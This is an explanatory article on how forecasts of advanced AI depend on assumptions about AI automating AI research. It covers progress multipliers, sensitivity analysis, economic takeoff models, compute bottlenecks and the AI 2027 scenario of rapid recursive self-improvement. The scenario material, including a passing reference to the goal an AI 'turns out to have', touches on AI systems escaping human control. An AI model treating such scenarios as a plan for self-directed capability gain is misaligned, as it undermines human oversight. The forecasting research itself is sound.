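# How AI timeline forecasts depend on assumptions about automated AI research

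## How automated research enters a forecast

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing a programmer's job or outperforming human experts at almost every intellectual task. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying researchers, pooling many people's predictions, extending trends in computing power or test scores, or building simulations. Published dates range from the next few years to the next century. Governments, investors and AI companies have plans that depend on these forecasts.

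Much of the disagreement comes from the possibility that AI systems will increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems. If they do, progress may speed up, and a date extrapolated from the historical trend would then be too late. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and gives AI that speeds up AI research as its example of what could cause the acceleration. The date then depends on how large the speed-up is, how quickly it grows and what limits it.

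### Milestones, dates and distributions

The choice of milestone can matter more than anything else in a forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and RAND researchers then checked. They point out that full automation requires deployment across the economy as well as capability, though they also cite the gap as an effect of question wording. On their account, a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Comparing the two dates requires forecasting how long the economy will take to absorb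 a new capability.

A single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so careful forecasts spread probability over many dates. A hypothetical forecaster might give a milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 15% in 2030, with the remaining 40% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative chance passes 50%, is 2030. The forecast has no average date, because "never" is not a year. Two people with these same beliefs could seem to disagree by two years if one quoted the mode and the other quoted the median.

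A narrative scenario describes one possible path and gives every event on it a date. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, has superintelligence arriving in December 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanies the scenario, gave a median of April 2028 for the same event, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Both the median and the interval are conditional on an earlier milestone being reached in March 2027. A scenario can be close to the median and still be unlikely to be right in all its details. If ten steps each have an independent 80% chance of happening, all ten happen about 11% of the time. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to one element of the story, the goal that the AI turns out to have. A wrong detail in a scenario is therefore weak evidence against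 the probability distribution behind it.

### The feedback loop

According to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, AI research largely consists of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing experiments for training models, and building the interfaces through which people use them. Much of this is software engineering, at which AI systems are already quite good. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into selecting experiments and implementing them. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because training data for coding is plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running.

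The loop starts when AI systems take over some AI research. Research then goes faster, and the company finds better algorithms sooner. These algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model takes over more of the research, speeding it up again. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use a new algorithm almost at once, whereas a new chip design takes a long time to produce at scale.

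Each pass through the loop may yield less than the one before. Hyperdimensional describes the sceptics' case as one of diminishing returns, in which ten times more computing power might raise a system's reliability from 90% to 99%, but the next tenfold increase would raise it only to 99.9%. Optimists answer that AI still has many easy efficiency gains left, and cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who puts the gains from human-led research at roughly fourfold a year. But that figure is the rate at which people have been finding improvements, so it doesn't show how hard the remaining ones will be to find, which is the sceptics' concern.

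AI can speed up one kind of research work much more than it speeds up overall progress. Uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people doing a given kind of work. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance when AI helps with the research than they would with the same effort without AI. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes coding 100 times faster, the whole project finishes only about twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar estimate for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply. They suppose that coding would go about 100 times faster, but their best guess is that algorithmic progress would go only about 5 times faster, since researchers would still have to wait for experiments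 and argue about what to try next.

Some evidence suggests the same gap exists in practice. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These self-reports may well be inflated. But even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be an uplift in employees' productivity, and a forecaster who used it as the progress multiplier would get a much earlier date than the evidence supports.

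Progress multipliers also need care because forecasters apply them to different quantities. Kokotajlo and Lifland count only software improvements. In a pilot forecasting exercise with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration of progress in terms of the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If added computation supplies half of that growth, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress only doubles the growth rate of effective compute.

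### A six-year example

The following example is purely illustrative, and its numbers are round ones that estimate nothing. A milestone lies 6 years away at the historical pace. Let $P$ be the progress made so far, measured in years at that pace, so that the milestone stands at $P = 6$. The progress multiplier $m$ is then the speed at which $P$ grows:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = m$$

Without help from AI, $m = 1$ and the wait is 6 years. If AI speeds up progress by a constant factor of 1.2, the wait is 6/1.2, or 5 years.

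The feedback loop enters when $m$ itself depends on $P$. Let the AI contribution start at 0.2 and double with every $k$ years of progress:

$$m = 1 + 0.2 \times 2^{P/k}$$

A small $k$ means strong feedback. Each small step of progress $dP$ takes a time $dP/m$, and adding up the steps gives the wait:

$$T = \int_0^6 \frac{dP}{1 + 0.2 \times 2^{P/k}} = 6 - \frac{k}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1 + 0.2 \times 2^{6/k}}{1.2}\right)$$

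| Assumption | Wait (years) | Progress after one calendar year | Multiplier on reaching the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 1$ | 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| $m = 1.2$, fixed | 5.0 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| $k = 4$ | 4.5 | 1.22 | 1.6 |
| $k = 2$ | 3.8 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| $k = 1$ | 2.5 | 1.32 | 13.8 |

The three cases with feedback start from the same multiplier, 1.2, but their dates span two years. Early data would do little to distinguish them. After one year, which is 40% of the wait in the fastest case, an observer would have to tell 1.22 years' worth of progress from 1.32. Real measurements are far less precise. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. When the present speed is this uncertain, a forecaster can't infer from the data how quickly it is growing,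 and has to assume a value for $k$ or something equivalent.

Published models are more elaborate, but some do essentially this calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then simulate a rising multiplier that shortens that time.

### Testing whether a forecast is robust

A forecast is robust if its date, or the practical conclusion drawn from it, survives plausible changes of assumption. The date in the example is not robust to changes in $k$, but a conclusion drawn from it might be. A regulator that needs two years to prepare and starts now has enough time whether $k$ is 1, 2 or 4. If it needs four years, it has enough time only when $k$ is 4, so it would have a strong reason to learn more about $k$.

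Doubt about the value of $k$ is parameter uncertainty, while doubt about the equation itself is structural uncertainty. For example, the AI contribution may not double at regular intervals of progress, or it may stop growing when computing power runs short. Modellers have well-developed methods for dealing with parameter uncertainty, called sensitivity analysis, which in its broad sense means varying a model's inputs to see how much its output changes.

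The simplest method is one-at-a-time variation, in which the modeller changes a single input and holds the rest fixed. With a baseline of $k = 2$ and a starting contribution of 0.2, the wait is 3.8 years. Halving or doubling $k$ gives waits of 2.5 and 4.5 years. Halving or doubling the starting contribution gives 4.6 and 2.8. The method needs few model runs and is easy to follow, but it leaves out cases in which both inputs are wrong at once, where the wait can be as short as 1.8 years or as long as 5.1. It also cannot detect interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another, as *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) illustrates with a model of flood risk. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls the result a perfunctory test of robustness. Modellers still use the method often. Among 18 papers from economics and finance,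 *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review, counted eight one-at-a-time analyses and five global ones (which vary all the inputs together), although 16 of the 18 models were nonlinear.

Monte Carlo sampling covers the combinations of inputs. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form the forecast distribution. If the nine combinations of low, middle and high values in the example are equally likely, the median wait is 3.6 years. The forecast is less objective than it looks, because the modeller chooses the distributions and whether the inputs move together. The waits run from 1.8 to 5.1 years if a large starting contribution always goes with strong feedback, but only from 3.2 to 3.8 years if it always goes with weak feedback. Each input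 has the same range in both cases, so a reader who checks the inputs separately would miss the difference. The spread by itself also doesn't show which input is responsible for it.

Variance-based analysis, a global method, answers that last question. It divides the variance of the output among the inputs, usually by means of Sobol indices. The first-order index of $k$, for instance, is

$$S_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[T \mid k]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

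To compute the share of variance due to $k$ alone, the modeller fixes $k$, averages the wait over all values of the other inputs, and sees how much that average varies as $k$ changes. Over the same nine combinations, with the inputs independent, $k$ accounts for about 59% of the variance and the starting contribution for about 41%, with less than 1% left for their interaction. Because the two inputs hardly interact over this range, varying them one at a time would have ranked them correctly, but it would not have shown the modeller that they hardly interact. An input's total index adds to its own effect every interaction it takes part in, so it no longer measures any single interaction, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes. The shares also depend on the ranges the modeller chose, so a narrower range for $k$ would make $k$ look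 less important. The method also needs many runs of the model. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for such analyses, gives a less technical reason why they are rare, which is that an honest analysis may reveal a spread too wide for the model to be of much use.

*Estimating Global Identifiability Using Conditional Mutual Information in a Bayesian Framework* (2023) makes explicit that Sobol indices apportion only the variability that comes from uncertain parameters. Like the ordinary forms of one-at-a-time variation and Monte Carlo sampling, they don't test the equation itself. In the example, the equation with $k = 1$ yields infinite progress after about 2.6 years, only about a month after the milestone, so something must be missing from it. If a shortage of computing power for experiments kept the multiplier from exceeding 2, the wait for $k = 1$ would rise from 2.5 to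 3.4 years. The wait for $k = 4$ would stay at 4.5 years because the multiplier never reaches the ceiling in that case. The gap between the strongest and weakest feedback would therefore shrink from two years to about one. Sampling $k$ and the starting contribution can't reveal this effect because the original equation has no ceiling to vary, so the modeller has to write a second equation and compare the dates.

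## Economic models of the research feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy released the Full Takeoff Model, an early forecast whose equations include AI speeding up AI research. It grew out of a simpler forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who compared two trends. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the computation a developer can afford. Cotra predicted that AI would reach that ability once a developer could afford the computation to train it. Davidson kept this structure but let both trends speed up as investment rises and AI takes over research tasks.

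*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model centred on three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function calculates output from capital, human labour, effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. In each step of the simulation, the economy invests part of its output, hardware research improves chips and software research improves algorithms. The largest training run then grows, and the resulting AI can do a larger share of tasks, including research tasks, so research in the next step produces more.

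Davidson defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks, and he measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of them. For *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the research institute Epoch AI coded his model and ran it on 10,000 random draws of its parameters. The median date for AGI was 2045, and the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years. Both figures exclude draws in which AGI had not arrived by 2100, so the median date over all draws would be later than 2045. The dates reflect Davidson's beliefs in 2022 and 2023 and are now out of date, but how they changed with the assumptions is still of interest.

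In Davidson's simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. At that ratio, a takeoff that took 3.6 years with AI's help would have taken about nine without it. The computation required to train AGI also mattered a great deal, and Epoch AI's "aggressive" variant of the analysis changed only the distribution for this requirement. Davidson illustrated the effect with his own probabilities, which drew on the model but were not its output. He gave a takeoff of under one year a 25% chance if the median requirement was $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations, using 2020 algorithms, and a 40% chance if the median was about $10^{31}$.

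Epoch AI also analysed which parameters mattered most, but called that analysis superficial. The model has so many parts that it is hard to see why the loop speeds up in some runs and fades in others. A much smaller model explains the difference with a single parameter.

### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose that AI does all of a company's research and that the company gets no new hardware. Let $S$ be software efficiency, the inverse of the computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. Let $I$ be all the research effort so far, and let $r$ be the number of times $S$ doubles whenever $I$ doubles. Measured relative to their starting values,

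$$S = I^{\,r}$$

The company can get more AI researchers only by making them cheaper to run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort therefore accumulates at a rate proportional to $S$, so that $dI/dt = cS$ for some constant $c$. Putting the two equations together gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = r\,\frac{cS}{I} = rc\,S^{\,1-1/r}$$

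If $r$ exceeds 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as software improves, and the acceleration sustains itself. If $r$ is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if $r$ is exactly 1, it stays constant.

Counting doublings gives the same answer. If $r = 2$, the next doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 1.41. The workforce has doubled, so this takes 1.41/2, or 71%, of the time the last doubling took. If $r = 0.5$, cumulative effort has to quadruple, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long as the last doubling took. The table shows the time to ten doublings, an improvement of about 1,000-fold, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes four months.

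| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.1 years |

Changing $r$ from 0.8 to 1.2 shifts the date of the example's 1,000-fold improvement by six years, so a forecaster who relies on this model needs to know $r$ quite precisely. When $r$ is below 1, the loop can't keep speeding up on its own, but AI still affects the date. With $r = 0.8$, the example still reaches a 1,000-fold improvement within a decade with no new chips.

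For any $r$ above 1, the equation reaches infinite efficiency at a finite date, which is 13.7 months away when $r = 2$. Real software must have some limit, so a simulation of the acceleration's size needs a ceiling on efficiency. The ceiling hardly affects how long the acceleration lasts, but it largely determines what sort of AI exists at the end. With $r = 2$ and a ceiling of ten doublings, progress stops after 13.2 months. Raising the ceiling to thirty doublings allows about a billion-fold improvement, and the extra twenty doublings take only about two more weeks.

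Davidson and Thomas Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, later used simulations to study this question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). The ceiling on efficiency was one of the least certain inputs. To estimate it, one of them interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, then had others review the guesses. Replying to a reader, he accepted that the real uncertainty about the ceiling was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on the most dramatic outcomes. Their Monte Carlo results therefore understate the spread of outcomes, and a better estimate of $r$ would not fix this.

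Twenty doublings in two weeks is hardly believable in any case. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even a company with infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill also note that economists developed the model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. A workforce that grows by orders of magnitude is well outside the range in which anyone has tested the model.

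### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ in two ways. The first method used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. But the uncertainties were very large, and the plausible values across the fields ranged from below 1 to above 1.

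Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind language models, because these models rely on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. The output measure is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume steady progress.

The second method used OpenAI's inputs from late 2022 onwards. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, cumulative effort eventually grows as fast as current effort, and $r$ is the ratio of the two growth rates. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models grew about threefold. In natural logarithms these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about 67% of research spending and weighted the inputs accordingly,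 which gives

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

The OpenAI figure is just below the threshold, whereas the central estimates from paper counts are above it. The OpenAI figure is probably too low because it leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise $r$. Neither method can show whether the loop would be self-sustaining.

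### The compute bottleneck

So far the number of AI researchers has been the only input to research. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and with fixed hardware that doesn't grow. Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If $K$ is research compute and $L$ is research labour, human or AI, then effective research effort is

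$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ reflects the importance of compute. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result.

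Let $\gamma$ be 2/3, close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of spending, and let $K$, $L$ and $F$ all start at 1. Labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2,

$$F = \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 100^{1/2}\right)^2 = 4^2 = 16$$

With an elasticity of 0.5,

$$F = \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 100^{-1}\right)^{-1} \approx 1.49$$

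With an elasticity of 2, a workforce 100 times as large multiplies research effort by 16, and one a million times as large would multiply it by more than 100,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, the hundredfold workforce multiplies research effort by about 1.5, and even the millionfold workforce would not raise that multiple above 1.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how this affects the condition for acceleration. If $\sigma$ is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering and the condition is still $r > 1$. If $\sigma$ equals 1, doubling the workforce raises research effort by less than double, so $r$ times labour's share must exceed 1. With a labour share of one third, $r$ would have to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment, and all their estimates fall below the threshold.

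If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, as in the example. Growth can then keep accelerating only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with constant research effort. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have started the acceleration.

The change can add years to the illustrative forecast. With $r = 2$ and AI labour as the only input, ten doublings took 1.1 years. If the first doubling still takes four months, but $\sigma$ equals 1 and labour's share is one third, each doubling takes 12% longer than the last and ten take 5.9 years.

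### What the data say about the bottleneck

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company has a reason to use more compute per employee. The more easily compute replaces labour, the more strongly the company should respond. If $w$ is the wage and $p$ the price of compute, the production function implies

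$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

so $\sigma$ is the slope of a regression line. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The headcounts don't distinguish researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute at all. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

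This baseline regression gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of the newest models, because researchers may need to test ideas at that scale and such tests take more compute as models grow. This gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. If the first version is right, $r > 1$ is enough for a self-sustaining loop, but if the second is right, limited compute would almost certainly stop the loop.

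The two versions give different results because the price of a single calculation fell greatly relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies bought far more compute per employee. This looks like substituting compute for labor if the input is compute, but like an unavoidable expense if the input is large experiments.

The second estimate uses data in which research compute is assumed to be a constant fraction of training compute, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant too. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

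The baseline estimate is less secure than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 when the sample is restricted to 2020 onwards, and with a standard error of 0.67, that is not statistically distinguishable from 1. It falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call their robustness results qualitatively similar, but by their own condition, a value below 1 means compute would eventually stop the acceleration.

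The sign of $\sigma - 1$ determines the loop's long-run outcome, but the date of a milestone depends on how much extra research effort is available before then. With an elasticity of 0.89 and the weights used above, a hundredfold workforce multiplies research effort by 3.6, and the ceiling is about 30. For a forecast that covers the next few years, this is much closer to having no ceiling than to the limit of 1.5.

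### Replies to the bottleneck argument

One reply is that better researchers need less compute because they can choose experiments more carefully and try ideas on small models first. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can predict large-scale results from tests at a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as constant, but if AI researchers were better than people at extrapolating from small tests, the number of useful experiments could rise even without new hardware.

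How far a software-only acceleration can go depends on whether small-scale results carry over to large models, and some evidence suggests they often don't. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite work by Gundlach and colleagues in which algorithmic progress was about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier. In an extreme version of this pattern, the available training compute limits how much new algorithms can help, and better ones have no effect until the company gets more chips. Small-scale experiments would then miss many of the most valuable improvements, and a software-only acceleration would stall even if AI researchers found excellent algorithms.

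Another reply is that hardware would not stay fixed. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and find that it could produce a self-sustaining acceleration in combination with the software loop, and possibly on its own. They expect the economic loop to be slower than the software loop, since raising money and building data centres take time. It could also meet political resistance, and they note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

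Ho and Whitfill think historical data can do little more to settle this dispute. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing how much the teams discover. They also suggest testing how well algorithms from small training runs work in large ones. Such experiments would measure substitution directly, but only a few companies could afford to run them at the frontier.

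### How strong the loop is now

The condition $r > 1$ applies once AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI's contribution can grow before then. Efficiency gains provide more AI research labour from the same chips, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so adding more copies of an AI with the same abilities would eventually achieve little, because the human-only tasks would limit progress. The paper leaves the bottleneck in experimental compute for later work.

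Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling each task and ask how strongly research effort responds to AI capability overall. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies the links of the loop together:

$$r \times e \times s > 1$$

Here $s$ is the number of ECI points a model gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of 2.72 (one natural-log unit), and $e$ is the proportional rise in research effort per additional ECI point. If one link is weak, the others must be stronger to compensate.

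Cunningham and colleagues estimate $s$ at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and scores. They set $r$ to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if $e$ is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

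Cunningham and colleagues infer $e$ from reported productivity because there is almost no direct evidence on it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

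The conclusion depends on two uncertain inputs: $r$ and how much engineers' productivity raises research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when every stage of development is counted. If research inputs still tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1. The 9% figure is based on the assumption that a fourfold uplift in engineers' productivity quadruples all research effort, but people are only one input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold.

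The table varies both and also includes the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls. It applies every productivity gain to the same 16 points, so the values in the 12-fold rows are too high if the employees were using more capable models than Opus 4.8.

| Reported uplift | How much it raises research effort | Loop strength if efficiency triples yearly | Loop strength if it grows tenfold yearly |
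|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 12-fold | 12-fold | 1.01 | 2.12 |
| 12-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.34 | 0.71 |

The results range from about a fifth of the threshold to twice the threshold. All the values above the threshold come from rows that mistakenly use an uplift as a progress multiplier, treating an uplift in people's work as an equal rise in total research effort. The rows that correct for this stay below the threshold even with the higher estimate of efficiency growth, so the evidence favours Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, though the margin is uncertain.

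An average over 16 points is also weak evidence about the next few. Cunningham and colleagues think $e$ is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI has become more valuable to OpenAI's researchers. But it also means research inputs are growing faster than threefold, and if software efficiency has not sped up to match, $r$ is below 1.

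In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They consider the evidence for each possible bottleneck less than overwhelming and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Whitfill co-authored all three studies that supply most of the estimates here, so agreement among them is not fully independent evidence.

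The pace of progress alone would not show whether the research feedback loop is self-amplifying. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification if research is very productive to begin with. Rising difficulty can later end the self-amplification. In the same model, if several companies share improvements, the field as a whole can pass the threshold for self-amplification even when no single company does.

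### Acceleration in only some abilities

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts that AI helps less become the bottleneck. If AI improves only a process that uses half of a training run's compute, overall efficiency can at most double. Similarly, faster coding alone can shorten a research project only so far. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance can at most become twice as fast.

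The acceleration could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. AI can most easily find better algorithms where testing them takes few resources, and progress there might carry over to mathematics and programming but much less to work without clear tests of success. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The forecast date for an AI that does a programmer's job could then move years earlier while the date for an AI that matches experts at almost everything barely changes. A model with a single measure of capability would move both dates together.

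## The AI 2027 scenario and the model behind it

In the AI 2027 scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over coding in March 2027 and surpasses people at every intellectual task nine months later. *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, a system called Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help.

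In January 2027, Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but its research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Agent-3, the scenario's superhuman coder, follows in March. According to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed, but overall progress is only 4 times faster because computing power is scarce. By the middle of the year, AI does most of the research and the multiplier is about 10. The next system, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher.

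The takeoff supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland gives a multiplier for each major milestone and estimates how long people alone would take to reach the next one without new chips.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Simulated time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
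| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

The 4-year figure excludes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best researcher exceeds the median one, measured on a logarithmic scale of skill.

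### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman coder by guessing how a company could use abundant coding labour to speed up its research. It could concentrate its chips on the most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power (1.2 to 2) and design more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5). Because the AI coders would all be copies of each other and might share blind spots, the estimate also includes a factor of 0.8 to 1. The product is about 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

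The same approach gave 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and acknowledged that it was also a reason to doubt their figure for the coder. They instead relied on two other estimates, 26 and 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got 26 by first imagining every researcher working 30 times faster on the same chips, leaving each with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would cut the pace of research to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research probably needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then cut the result by about half to account for lost diversity.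 Keeping the poll's 60% would have roughly doubled the final figure.

The estimate of 24 comes from five current or former employees of frontier AI companies, who guessed how much faster progress would be with 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical value to get a figure for software alone, then multiplied by 2.5, as in their other estimate, to account for making every worker as good as the best. They derived the 2.5 from the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were surprised that the two estimates agreed, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates include this factor.

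The last two multipliers extrapolate from differences between human researchers to abilities no researcher has ever had. In the survey, the estimated gap in research taste between a company's median and best researchers was a factor of 3.25. Two such gaps multiply to about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the same reasoning would have given a further factor of about 18, but AI 2027 uses 8 to allow for diminishing returns.

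### How the takeoff fits into a year

If the multiplier grows exponentially from $m_1$ to $m_2$ while the company works through $H$ years of human-only research, the stage takes

$$T = H\,\frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

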